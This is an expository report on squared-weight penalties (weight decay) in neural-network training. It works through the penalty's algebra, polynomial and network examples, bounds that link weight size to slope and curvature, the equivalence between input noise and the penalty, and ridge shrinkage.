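# Penalties on weight size in neural-network training, and why small weights are taken to give smoother functions

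## The regularised error: data fit plus a penalty on weight size

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, chiefly its weights, and training is a search for values that make its outputs match a set of examples. Very often, the person training the network also adds to the error a term that grows with the squares of the weights, so that of two networks that match the examples about equally well, the one with smaller weights scores better. Statisticians call this technique ridge regression, and people who train neural networks call it L2 regularisation or weight decay. The usual justification is that small weights keep the output from varying wildly between data points. This is nearly self-evident for a straight-line model, where the weight is the slope of the line, but it has been disputed for neural networks since the 1990s.

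### A network, its error and overfitting

Take a small network with one input x, one output y, and a single layer of hidden units between them. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function h, for instance the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values plus one more constant:

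y(x) = c + v₁h(a₁x + b₁) + v₂h(a₂x + b₂) + …

The multipliers a and v are the weights, and the added constants b and c are the biases. Each b shifts its hidden unit's curve along the x axis, and c moves the whole output up or down.

Training data consist of inputs xₙ, each with a target tₙ that the network should output. The sum-of-squares error measures the misfit:

E(w) = ½ Σₙ (y(xₙ) − tₙ)²

Here w stands for all the weights together, and the ½ is there only to cancel a 2 when one differentiates. E is zero exactly when the function passes through every training point. For a network no formula gives the weights that minimise E, so training proceeds by gradient descent. The gradient ∇E is the list of E's derivatives, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which E rises fastest. Gradient descent starts from random weights and takes many small steps the other way:

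w ← w − η∇E

The number η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Low error on the training data is of little use if the network predicts badly on other data. The generalisation error is the error on new data drawn from the same source as the training data. *Generalization*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that this error cannot be computed exactly because that would take an endless supply of data. Practitioners estimate it on held-out examples that were not used to set the weights. Real targets usually contain noise, and a function flexible enough to pass through every training point reproduces the noise along with the pattern. This fitting of noise is called overfitting, and it raises the error on new data. A gap between training error and held-out error does not by itself prove that anything has gone wrong. The held-out error is what matters, and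 the best predictors in deep learning often do far better on their training data than on held-out data.

### The penalty and the decay update

To discourage overfitting, training can minimise the regularised error in place of E:

E(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ wᵢ²

The second term is the squared-weight penalty. The penalty coefficient λ, a number that is zero or positive, sets how much weight size counts against data fit. The derivative of (λ/2)wᵢ² is λwᵢ, so the gradient of the regularised error is ∇E + λw, and a step of gradient descent becomes

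w ← w − η(∇E + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇E

Each step therefore multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 and then makes the usual correction for the data. This update rule is called weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.999, and a weight with no influence on the error would fall to about 37% of its starting value in a thousand steps. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, write the same rule in continuous time and note that without the data gradient the weights would decay exponentially.

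Adding the penalty to the error is algebraically equivalent to decaying the weights in the update step under plain gradient descent. The two methods differ under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

Training settles where the gradients of the data error and the penalty cancel, at ∇E = −λw, so each weight equals −1/λ times the derivative of E with respect to it. A weight can stay large only if increasing its size further would still reduce the data error appreciably, and a weight that has no effect on E ends at zero.

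### What the penalty coefficient does

At λ = 0, training gives the unpenalised fit. As λ grows without limit, the penalty outweighs the data-fit term and the weights go to 0. If the output bias c is not penalised, the network in that limit outputs the mean of the targets for every input.

A single weight shows everything in between. Suppose the error is E = 2(w − 3)², so that the data alone would put w at 3. The regularised error is 2(w − 3)² + (λ/2)w². Setting its derivative, 4(w − 3) + λw, to zero gives

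w = 12/(4 + λ)

| λ | w | data error E | penalty | regularised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.72 | 2.88 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| 36 | 0.3 | 14.58 | 1.62 | 16.20 |

The data error rises with every row of the table. A penalty can only worsen the fit to the training data, so it is justified only if it improves predictions on new data. The 4 in the formula is the second derivative of E, which measures how sharply the error rises as w moves away from 3. When λ equals this second derivative, the penalty halves the weight. The decay update converges to the same weights as the formula. With λ = 4 and η = 0.1, the rule is w ← 0.6w − 0.4(w − 3), or w ← 0.2w + 1.2. Starting from 3, it gives 1.8, 1.56, 1.512 and so on towards 1.5, where the decay subtracts 0.6 at each step and the data gradient adds 0.6 back.

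Instead of adding a penalty, we can limit the size of the weights and minimise E over the ball Σwᵢ² ≤ r². Any w* that minimises the regularised error for some λ also minimises E over the ball whose radius r is the length of w*. Any other w in that ball has a penalty no larger than that of w*, so if it also had a smaller E, its regularised error would be smaller, which contradicts the choice of w*. In the example, λ = 1 corresponds to the limit |w| ≤ 2.4, and a radius r below 3 corresponds to λ = 12/r − 4. When E is bowl-shaped, as it is for linear models, every radius smaller than the length of the unpenalised solution has a matching λ. A network's E has many dips, so the best point inside a given ball may not minimise the regularised error for any λ, although it still satisfies the balance condition ∇E = −λw for some λ ≥ 0.

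In practice people choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest held-out error.

### Differing conventions for λ

The effect of a given λ depends on how the penalty is written. Some authors leave out the ½ and write λΣw², which doubles the penalty for the same λ. In the one-weight example, λ = 1 then gives w = 2 instead of 2.4. *SGD*, the gradient-descent routine in the PyTorch library for training networks, adds λw to the gradient, which corresponds to the penalty with the ½. Its default λ is 0, so the penalty applies only if the user sets a nonzero value.

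Authors also differ over whether E is a sum over the training examples or an average. Dividing a summed error by the number of examples n, but not the penalty, makes the penalty n times as strong relative to the error, so λ must also be divided by n to get the same solution. With 10,000 examples, λ = 0.0001 on an averaged error is equivalent to λ = 1 on a summed one. On a lecture slide, Abu-Mostafa of Caltech writes the penalty as (λ/N)Σw², with N the number of examples, and the shrinking factor as 1 − 2ηλ/N. If the error on the slide is the mean of the squared errors, the same λ gives the same minimum as in the form above, ½ of the summed squares plus (λ/2)Σw², because the two expressions differ only by a constant factor.

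The right decay setting also depends on how the software defines the error. In the code for Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, the library's squared error omits the factor ½, which doubles its gradient. The code compensates by halving the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.025. The optimiser applies the decay separately from the error, so the code must also double the decay setting from 1/3 to 2/3 to keep the shrinkage at 1/60 per step.

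The third difference is whether the penalty includes the biases. Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, sums the squares of all weights and biases. Dive into Deep Learning leaves the bias out, because shrinking it shifts the predictions without making the output any less sensitive to the inputs. If the targets are temperatures near 290 kelvin, for example, shrinking the bias pulls every prediction towards absolute zero. The textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* adds that each bias controls only a single variable, so leaving it unpenalised adds little variance, and that penalising it can cause significant underfitting, meaning that the model fits even the training data poorly. PyTorch users who pass all of a network's parameters to the optimiser penalise the biases too, unless they put them in a separate group with a coefficient of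 0.

The units of the inputs matter as well as those of the targets. If one input changes from metres to millimetres, its weight must be divided by 1,000 to keep the function the same, which divides its contribution to the penalty by a million. The common precaution is to rescale all inputs to a similar spread before training.

### A ninth-degree polynomial through ten noisy points

The standard picture of what the penalty does comes from curve fitting, and the best-known version is in Bishop (2006), in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. The data are ten points spaced evenly from x = 0 to x = 1, with targets equal to sin(2πx) plus a little random noise. The model is a polynomial

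y(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_M x^M

whose coefficients minimise the sum-of-squares error. With M = 0 or 1 the curve is too stiff to follow the sine. With M = 3 it follows well. With M = 9 there are ten coefficients for ten points, so the curve passes through every point and E is exactly zero, but between the points, and most of all near the ends, it oscillates wildly. On 100 fresh points from the same source the error is small for M between 3 and 8 and very large for M = 9.

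The coefficients show how the curve does this. Here are some of them for M = 9, first without a penalty and then with the squared-weight penalty at two strengths.

| term | λ = 0 | λ ≈ 0.000000015 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 232.37 | 4.74 | −0.05 |
| x³ | 48,568.31 | −31.97 | −0.05 |
| x⁵ | 640,042.26 | 55.28 | −0.02 |
| x⁶ | −1,061,800.52 | 41.32 | −0.01 |
| x⁷ | 1,042,400.18 | −45.95 | 0.00 |
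| x⁸ | −557,682.99 | −91.53 | 0.00 |
| x⁹ | 125,201.43 | 72.68 | 0.01 |

At x = 1 every power of x equals 1, so the height of the curve is the sum of the coefficients. Without the penalty, terms of opposite sign and around a million in size cancel to leave 0.26. The curve hits the ten noisy targets through such cancellation, but the data don't constrain how the terms cancel away from those points.

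The λ that fixes this is only e⁻¹⁸, about 15 billionths, and the resulting fit is close to the sine. So small a λ is enough because the squares of the published unpenalised coefficients add up to about 3 × 10¹², which would give the exact fit a penalty of roughly 23,000. The coefficients in the middle column give a penalty of about 0.00016. At λ = 1 the penalty is far too strong. The cubic that Bishop's table gives for the same data has coefficients 0.31, 7.99, −25.43 and 17.37 (the column is headed M = 6, but four coefficients make a cubic). This curve fits well, but at λ = 1 it would have a penalty of about 506, whereas a flat line at zero has a sum-of-squares error against the sine of only about 2.25. The minimum therefore lies close to the flat line, and the fit is poor again. Which weights count as "small" depends on the target function, and a sine wave needs coefficients in the tens.

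Huge cancelling coefficients also appear in other linear models whenever two inputs carry nearly the same information. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of two thermometers side by side, with readings x₁ and x₂. The models x₁ + x₂ and 501x₁ − 499x₂ agree whenever the thermometers do. But the second equals x₁ + x₂ + 500(x₁ − x₂), so a discrepancy of a hundredth of a degree moves its output by 5 degrees. The squared weights sum to 2 in the first model and to 500,002 in the second, so almost any positive λ is enough to make the regularised error favour the first. On the interval from 0 to 1, x⁸ and x⁹ are a similar pair.

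A larger experiment in the same textbook shows overfitting build up during gradient descent. The model is linear with 200 weights, the training set has 300 noisy examples, and the error is half the mean squared difference. Ignoring the inputs would give a held-out error of 1.5, and the true weights would give 0.5. In one run without a penalty, the held-out error reached 0.89 after two passes through the data and then climbed to 1.61 by the fiftieth, worse than ignoring the inputs. With λ = 1/3, it ended at 0.87. Stopping the unpenalised run after its second pass would have given most of that gain, so the main advantage of the penalty here was not having to find the right moment to stop.

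### From polynomials to networks

The terms of a polynomial (1, x, x² and so on) are fixed in advance and fitting sets only their coefficients, so small coefficients directly limit how steep the curve can be. The slope at x is w₁ + 2w₂x + … + 9w₉x⁸, so between 0 and 1 its size cannot exceed |w₁| + 2|w₂| + … + 9|w₉|. For the coefficients at λ = 1 that sum is below 1, while the sine reaches a slope of 6.3. Large coefficients do not always give a steep slope, because their terms may cancel.

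Training adjusts the weights a and biases b inside each hidden unit, which set where the unit's curve bends and how sharply, along with the weights v that combine the units. The slope of the output involves products of weights from the two layers, so a smaller weight in one layer can be offset by a larger one in the other. Dive into Deep Learning warns that its account of weight size applies directly only to linear models, "whose weights are the slopes of the function itself". Course notes from Willamette University base the choice of penalty on an "informal observation" that overfitted curves with strongly curved regions need large weights. Bishop's 1995 report introduces overfitting through the polynomial analogy and then states that penalties of this form encourage the network function to be smooth. The analogy alone does not support that claim, because it does not cover how a hidden unit's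 own weights shape the curve.

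## From removing idle weights to limiting slope: the smoothness argument, 1986 to 1995

Weight decay was first used in neural-network training for a reason unrelated to smoothness. In *Experiments on learning by back propagation*, Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton (1986) trained a small network on artificial sound patterns. Each pattern was 54 numbers giving the energy in six frequency bands at nine moments, and the network had to decide whether the signal stayed level or rose at the start. Random noise in every number made the rise hard to detect. At each update, they made the usual correction for the data and also subtracted 0.001% of every weight.

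Plaut and colleagues gave two reasons for using weight decay. It removes weights that don't help reduce the error, and it makes the network easier to interpret. The remaining weights settle where the decay balances the gradient from the data, so the size of a weight shows how strongly the error depends on it. This made it much easier to see which feature of the input each hidden unit responded to. They also noted that the decay amounts to adding a squared-weight penalty to the error, but they did not mention smoothness.

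They did not present the decay as a cure for overfitting either. They first trained on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, but the network relied on the particular noise in those examples and did poorly on new ones. They fixed this by generating fresh examples for every update, so that no accidental pattern in the noise could persist. After 10,000 updates of 25 examples each, the network classified 97.8% of patterns correctly, which they thought was close to the best possible.

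A decay of 0.001% per update is also very weak, taking only about 10% off a weight that nothing else acts on over 10,000 updates. To eliminate idle weights, the decay would have to pass through the momentum term, which carries part of each weight change over into the next. At their setting of 0.99, momentum multiplies the effect of a constant decay by about a hundred, and an idle weight would then fall to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value over the same number of updates.

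Evidence that the penalty improves predictions came a year later, in Hinton's *Learning translation invariant recognition in a massively parallel network* (1987), on recognising a pattern wherever it appears in the input. According to Nowlan and Hinton, in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, that paper showed the squared-weight penalty greatly improving generalisation on a very difficult task. They added that a good theoretical justification for the penalty is hard to find for networks with several layers. They still gave the 1986 explanation that weights that are not critical decay away, and a network with fewer free parameters generalises better.

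One of Nowlan and Hinton's experiments does not fit that explanation well. The network received a ten-bit pattern and a copy shifted by one place, and had to report whether the shift was left or right. Trained on only 100 cases without a penalty, it got 67.3% of the test cases right. Weight elimination, a penalty that works like the squared-weight penalty for small weights but levels off for large ones, raised this to 89.8%. Nowlan and Hinton's more flexible penalty, which pulls weights towards several shared values that are themselves adjusted during training, raised it to 97.1%. None of the important shared values was at zero, and they concluded that this network did not contain many inessential weights. If so, penalising weights probably improved results on this task in some way other than by removing idle ones.

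### Tikhonov's penalty on the function itself

Mathematicians already had a penalty that was explicitly about smoothness, and it measured the function and not the weights. It goes back to the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. For a function y(x) on the interval from a to b, Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, writes the general form as

Ω(y) = Σᵣ ∫ₐᵇ hᵣ(x) (dʳy/dxʳ)² dx

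The index r runs from 0 to a highest order R. The user chooses the functions hᵣ, which set how much each order of derivative counts. None of these functions may be negative, and the last must be positive. With only the r = 1 term, the penalty is the squared slope added up along the x axis, and with only the r = 2 term it is the squared second derivative, or curvature, added up the same way.

These measures are sensitive to even small ripples. The line y = x from 0 to 1 has a squared slope of 1 and no curvature. Adding a ripple of height 0.01 that completes 50 cycles gives y = x + 0.01 sin(100πx). The change would barely show on a plot, yet the integral of the squared slope rises from 1 to 5.9, and that of the squared curvature rises from 0 to about 487,000. A penalty on either measure therefore discourages the rapid oscillation seen in overfitted curves.

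Tikhonov's penalty also depends on the weights only through the function they produce. The squared-weight penalty can change even when the function stays the same, as in an example that Plaut and colleagues devised to study learning speed. Replacing a hidden unit with n identical copies, each with 1/n of the original output weight, leaves the network's function unchanged, and so leaves Tikhonov's penalty unchanged. But if the unit had an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 4, splitting it into four copies with output weights of 1 lowers the sum of squared weights from 17 to 8. If both weights were 1, the same split raises the sum from 2 to 4.25.

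People kept using the squared-weight penalty largely because its gradient takes almost no computation. A penalty on curvature requires the derivatives, with respect to every weight, of the network's second derivatives with respect to its inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, defines such a penalty as the sum of the squared second derivatives over the training points, and notes that an extended form of back-propagation (the standard method of computing gradients in a network) can compute its gradient. He calls this a more direct way to reduce curvature than weight decay.

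### Weight size as a stand-in for smoothness

The claim that small weights would themselves produce smoothness appeared around 1990. Ji, Snapp and Psaltis (1990), in *Generalizing smoothness constraints from discrete samples*, modified back-propagation to also reduce the number of hidden units and the sizes of the weights. In their simulations, the resulting network interpolated smoothly between the training points. Because they reduced both at once, the result does not show how much of the smoothness came from the smaller weights. In 1992 David MacKay, who developed a Bayesian treatment of network training, still described a smoother function as something people hoped to get by penalising large weights.

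In his 1995 report on complexity control, Bishop states as an effect what had earlier been a hope, that penalizing large weights gives smoother functions. In his textbook of the same year, he gives a two-part justification that he calls heuristic. First, an overfitted function has regions of large curvature, and a network needs fairly large weights to produce them. Second, when the weights are small, each hidden unit works in the central, nearly straight part of its S-shaped curve, so the whole network is approximately linear.

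His illustration does not really test this reasoning. He took 30 noisy points from the curve 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx) and fitted them with a network of 30 bell-shaped hidden units, one centred on each point. Without a penalty, the network badly overfitted the points. With λ = 40 the fit lay close to the true curve, and with λ = 1,000 it was too flat. But the bells' positions are fixed and the penalty applies only to their heights, so the model is linear in its weights, like the ninth-degree polynomial. The example has no weights inside S-shaped units, and for those the argument has to rely on the calculus.

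### The cap on slope

Write a network with one input as

f(x) = c + Σⱼ uⱼ tanh(vⱼx + bⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the weight from the input to hidden unit j, and uⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. (The first network in this report had the letters a and v in these two places.) The derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), which equals 1 at z = 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides. By the chain rule the slope of the network is

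f′(x) = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ (1 − tanh²(vⱼx + bⱼ))

The factor in brackets is never above 1, so at every x

|f′(x)| ≤ Σⱼ |uⱼvⱼ|

The last step links this to squared weights. Because (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative, |uv| is at most ½(u² + v²). Therefore

|f′(x)| ≤ ½ Σⱼ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²)

The right-hand side is the squared-weight penalty divided by λ. So the penalty limits how steep the function can be everywhere, including between the training points and far outside them. This limit still holds if the penalty includes the biases, because their squares can only increase the right-hand side.

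Each term in the cap is a product of two weights, so tripling every weight multiplies the cap by nine. For a single unit with u = v = 1, the function is tanh(x), and both its steepest slope and the cap are 1. With u = v = 3, the function is 3 tanh(3x), which rises three times as far in a third of the distance, so its steepest slope is 9, again equal to the cap.

The same inequality shows how λ limits slope. A network with all its u and v at zero outputs a constant and has some data error E₀. It has no penalty on its u and v, so the minimum of the regularised error cannot be above E₀. At the minimum, the penalty is therefore at most E₀, and the slope is at most E₀/λ. For the ten points from the sine curve in the polynomial example, a flat line at zero has an error of about 2.25 if we leave out the noise. With λ = 1, no tanh network at the minimum can be steeper than 2.25 anywhere, however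 many hidden units it has. The sine reaches a slope of 6.3, which the bound allows only if λ is below about 0.36.

The same argument holds with several inputs. The square root of the sum of the squared weights into hidden unit j replaces |vⱼ|, and the cap applies to the slope in the steepest direction.

### Curvature and the near-linear range

Differentiating once more gives the curvature. The second derivative of tanh(z) is never larger in size than 4/(3√3), or about 0.77, a value it reaches near z = ±0.66. Each unit now contributes one factor of u and two of v, so

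|f″(x)| ≤ 0.77 Σⱼ |uⱼ|vⱼ²

Tripling every weight raises this cap 27-fold. The sum of squares, S = Σ(u² + v²), limits curvature too. For a given S, |u|v² is largest when a single unit has v² twice u², which gives |f″(x)| ≤ (8/27) S^(3/2). Quartering S therefore cuts the cap on curvature to an eighth and the cap on slope to a quarter.

Input weights affect curvature more than output weights do. For example, 4 tanh(x) and tanh(4x) both have squared weights that sum to 17 and a steepest slope of 4. But 4 tanh(x) bends gently over a wide stretch, with a maximum curvature of 3.1, while tanh(4x) looks like a step and has a maximum curvature of 12.3. A squared-weight penalty with a single λ for all the weights is the same for both functions, so it is a rather crude way to prevent sharp bends.

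Bishop's textbook recommends separate coefficients for the two layers for a different reason: they can be adjusted to offset a change in the units of the inputs or targets. With coefficients λ₁ for the input weights and λ₂ for the output weights, the cap on slope becomes the penalty divided by √(λ₁λ₂). Because the cap depends only on the product of the coefficients, a user could raise λ₁ and lower λ₂ by the same factor to discourage sharp bends without changing the relation between penalty and slope.

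The second half of Bishop's justification, the near-linear range, follows from the same bound. For small z, tanh(z) is close to z. At z = 0.1 it falls short by 0.3%, at 0.5 by 8%, at 1 by 24%, and at 2 by just over half. If the weights and biases are small enough to keep every vⱼx + bⱼ within a few tenths of zero, the network's output is roughly

c + Σⱼ uⱼbⱼ + (Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ) x

which is a straight line. The biases need not actually be small for this. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight wherever it lies, and a unit with a small v travels only a short stretch of its curve as x runs over the data. The formula for curvature contains no bias for the same reason.

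As λ rises from zero, the limit on curvature tightens faster than the limit on slope, so the network tends towards a straight line before it becomes a constant function at very large λ. This is a reasonable default when data are few, but a poor one when the true relation has a sharp threshold.

### More layers

Deeper networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a nonlinear function, the activation, to each number in the result. Suppose the activation's slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, as is true of tanh and of the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

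The Lipschitz constant of a network is the steepest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the first weight matrix W₁ can stretch that distance by at most its norm ‖W₁‖, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. Adding biases shifts both points equally, so the distance doesn't change. The activation can't increase the distance, because its slope is at most 1. The next matrix stretches the distance by at most ‖W₂‖, and so on. After L layers the outputs are at most ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖…‖W_L‖d apart, so the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layer norms.

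Squared weights come in through two more inequalities. The norm of a matrix is never larger than the square root of the sum of its squared entries. And the product of L positive numbers is at most the L-th power of their average. Putting these together, and writing Σw² for the sum over all the weights of the network,

Lipschitz constant ≤ (Σw²/L)^(L/2)

For L = 2 this is the earlier cap, ½Σw². For L = 3, cutting Σw² from 12 to 3 cuts the cap from 8 to 1. The quantity that matters is the average sum of squares per layer:

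| Σw²/L | cap, 2 layers | cap, 3 layers | cap, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

Halving every weight divides the cap by 2 to the power L, which is about a thousand for ten layers, so depth makes the cap very sensitive to weight size. Depth also makes the cap so large that it is nearly useless as a limit on slope. A layer with 10,000 weights of typical size 0.1, which is modest, has a sum of squares of 100. Ten such layers give the cap in the bottom right entry of the table, and a useful network is obviously less steep than that.

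Much of the gap between the cap and the network's steepest slope comes from replacing each matrix's norm with the square root of its sum of squared weights. For example, three ReLU layers that each have the 100 × 100 identity matrix as their weights pass positive inputs on unchanged. Each matrix has norm 1, but its sum of squares is 100, which has a square root of 10. The network's steepest slope is therefore 1, while the cap from squared weights is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

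### What a cap on slope leaves open

The inequalities prove that a steep function needs large weights. If a two-layer tanh network has slope s at some point, its squared weights must sum to at least 2s. Fitting noise often requires steep stretches, because to fit two nearby training points with different targets, the function must change by the full difference over a short distance. Overfitting of that kind therefore requires large weights, which the penalty discourages.

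Large weights do not imply a rough function, because a network can have a high cap and a gentle slope. In a network with units 100 tanh(x) and −100 tanh(x), the two cancel and the output is flat, although the cap is about 10,000. The single unit tanh(100x + 1,000) has a cap of about 5,000, but for x between −1 and 1 its output is 1 to hundreds of decimal places. Its only steep rise is at x = −10, far from any data.

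A cap also limits only the steepest possible slope and gives little information about the typical one. The function 3 tanh(3x) reaches its cap of 9 at x = 0, but its average slope between −10 and 10 is 0.3. Nine units that each compute tanh(x) add up to 9 tanh(x), which has the same cap but still has a slope of 3.8 at x = 1, where 3 tanh(3x) has almost levelled off.

Training uses the penalty to choose between candidate functions, so it matters in practice whether the candidate with smaller weights is smoother, and it isn't always. The function 2 tanh(2x) has squared weights that sum to 8 and a maximum slope of 4, while 0.1 tanh(10x) has squared weights that sum to about 100 and a maximum slope of 1. Critics in the 1990s based their case on smooth functions that cannot be represented without large weights.

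A cap on slope also does not explain why the penalty would keep a network from fitting noise. In the example of ten points on a sine curve, spaced one-ninth apart, any cap that lets the network follow the sine must allow a slope of 6.3, so the output can change by 0.7 between neighbouring points. Where the sine is fairly flat, that leaves enough room to fit noise of a few tenths. If the penalty still keeps a network from following this noise, the reason must be the total penalty on all the bends, summed over the hidden units, which the cap on the steepest slope does not describe. Later work established exactly what this total measures for ReLU networks.

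### Input noise and the squared slope

Penalising slope and penalising weights coincide exactly in one setting. The argument for this starts from another way to avoid overfitting, which is to add a little random noise to each input every time it is used in training. Intuitively, the noise blurs each data point, so the network cannot fit it precisely. Sietsma and Dow (1991) had shown experimentally that this can improve generalisation, and Bishop worked out how it affects the error.

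Let ξ be the noise on a single input x, with mean zero and variance σ², drawn afresh each time. For small noise the output is approximately

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξy′(x) + ½ξ²y″(x)

Put this into the squared error ½(y − t)², multiply out, and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ average to zero and ξ² averages to σ², which leaves

½(y − t)² + ½σ²(y′)² + ½σ²(y − t)y″

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is a penalty on squared slope, of Tikhonov's type with r = 1. The third involves the curvature, which takes a lot of computation. It also has no lower bound, so a program minimising this expression directly could reach a meaningless solution.

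Bishop's contribution was to show that the third term drops out. Without noise on the inputs, the function with the lowest error gives, at each x, the average of the targets that occur there. The small input noise moves this best function by an amount of order σ². Averaged over the targets at x, then, y − t is itself of order σ² at the minimum. The third term already carries a factor of σ², so it becomes of order σ⁴ and is negligible beside the second. To this accuracy, training with input noise gives the same function as training without it on the regularised error

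½ Σₙ (y(xₙ) − tₙ)² + ½σ² Σₙ y′(xₙ)²

With several inputs, the expression sums the squared slopes in all input directions. Bishop presents minimising it directly as a practical alternative to training with noise. In his report on complexity control, he points out that methods that process the whole data set at once would otherwise need many noisy copies of it.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the noise must be small compared with the distance over which the function bends. For a tanh unit with input weight v, that distance is about 1/|v|, so with a weight of 100 the noise must be well below 0.01. Second, the network must be flexible enough to represent the average target at each x. Third, the data set must be large, because the derivation takes that limit. With few points, the last sum includes the slope only at those points, so a function that is flat at each training input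 and jumps halfway between them would incur no penalty. Noise of moderate size would push some inputs across those jumps and raise the error, but the approximation would then no longer apply.

For classification, where the output y is a probability between 0 and 1 and training uses a different error called cross-entropy, Bishop finds a similar penalty in which each squared slope is divided by y(1 − y). The penalty on a given slope is smallest at y = ½, where the network gives both classes equal probability. Dividing by y(1 − y) multiplies the squared slope by 4 there and by about 100 at y = 0.99.

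Now let the model be linear, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Its slope in the direction of input i is wᵢ everywhere, and its curvature is zero, so the expansion has no higher terms to neglect. Adding noise of any size to the inputs adds exactly

½σ² Σᵢ wᵢ²

to the average error on each example. Over N examples this is the squared-weight penalty with λ = Nσ². With 100 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.1, for instance, λ is 1. The bias is not in the sum, which agrees with the common practice of leaving biases unpenalised.

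The two thermometers from earlier illustrate the equivalence. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, the output of x₁ + x₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.014 degrees, and that of 501x₁ − 499x₂ has one of about 7 degrees. These standard deviations are proportional to the lengths of the weight vectors.

In a network with hidden units, the two penalties differ because the slope at a data point is Σuⱼvⱼ(1 − tanh²(vⱼxₙ + bⱼ)) rather than a single weight. The saturated unit tanh(100x + 1,000) is again an example. On data between −1 and 1, small input noise has no effect on its output, so the noise penalty is zero, while its squared-weight penalty is about 5,000λ. The cap guarantees that small weights keep the noise penalty small, but the noise penalty can also be small when the weights are large.

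### Reed and Marks: before and after

In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) give one of the clearest small examples of the effect. They trained a network with two inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 10 units, and one output (671 weights, counting biases) on 31 points from two classes in the plane. A straight line would almost separate the classes, which overlap slightly.

Without a penalty, the boundary where the output crosses 0.5 was very nonlinear and bent to fit individual points. They drew only that contour because the output changed so steeply between classes that other contours would have added nothing. They judged the result unlikely to generalise well because the network had 671 weights for 31 points.

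For the comparison, Reed and Marks trained a network of the same shape for 200 epochs (passes through the data) without decay, then switched on a decay of 0.0001 per update and continued to 5,000 epochs in total. The resulting surface was simple and smooth, essentially that of a single S-shaped unit, and showed no obvious sign of overfitting despite the long training. This decay was ten times the rate that Plaut and colleagues used, but it was still gentle, since by itself it would shrink an idle weight by about 38% over the remaining 4,800 epochs. Their update subtracts the decay separately from the gradient step, so λ in the regularised error is the decay divided by the learning rate, or 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01.

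Their second example is better controlled but less favorable to weight decay. They trained one network without decay until it classified every training point correctly, at about 11,000 epochs, and again got a complicated boundary with steep transitions. They trained another network from the same initial weights, raising the decay in steps to 0.001 by epoch 4,000. After 20,000 epochs its surface was smoother and its transitions more gradual, though they conceded that it was arguably still somewhat overfitted. They then lowered the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.01 and trained for another 1,000 epochs, and the surface became smoother still. They explained this as a shift in the balance between error and decay, which is consistent with the arithmetic, because with the decay unchanged, the smaller learning rate tripled λ from 0.033 to 0.1.

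These pictures are judged by eye, and in the first example the simple answer was bound to look good because a line could almost separate the classes. They do show steep transitions becoming gradual in a network whose hidden weights are trained, which the polynomial and Bishop's bell-shaped units could not show. Reed and Marks chose λ = 0.001 "rather arbitrarily", as a round number that people often cite, and found it difficult to predict what value a given problem needs.

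## Shrinkage, noise and prior belief: what the penalty does to the weights, 1991 to 1995

Statisticians had a reason to penalise squared weights, unrelated to smooth curves, long before people who train networks took up the idea. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, wrote about linear models whose inputs carry overlapping information. For these models, least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the sum-of-squares error E, often gave weights that were far too large and sometimes had the wrong sign. Such weights made no sense to engineers who wanted to use them to control a process. Hoerl and Kennard called warning these engineers not to interpret the individual weights "a useless caution in practice". Ridge regression minimises the regularised error instead.

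### How noise gets into the weights

Suppose again that two thermometers sit side by side, with readings x₁ and x₂ of about 10 degrees that typically differ by 0.01 degrees. The true target is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and there are 100 training examples. Raising both weights together changes the output a great deal, so E rises steeply in that direction, and its second derivative h, for a step of unit length, is about 20,000. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes the output by hundredths of a degree, and h is only about 0.005.

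Noise of variance σ² in the targets shifts the least-squares weights along each direction by a random amount with variance σ²/h. In the flat direction the standard deviation is 1/√0.005, or about 14, so least squares typically returns weights like 11 and −9 when the true ones are 1 and 1. As long as the thermometers agree as closely as they did in training, the prediction is off by only about 0.1 degrees. But if the first thermometer drifts by half a degree, the prediction moves by 5.5 degrees instead of the 0.5 degrees the true weights would give.

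### The shrinkage formula

Near its minimum w*, the error is roughly a bowl. If we turn the axes of weight space to line up with the bowl's steep and flat directions, then

E(w) ≈ E(w*) + ½ Σⱼ hⱼ(wⱼ − wⱼ*)²

Turning the axes does not change the sum of squared weights, so the penalty is still (λ/2)Σwⱼ² and we can treat each direction separately. Setting the derivative h(w − w*) + λw to zero gives

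w = h/(h + λ) · w*

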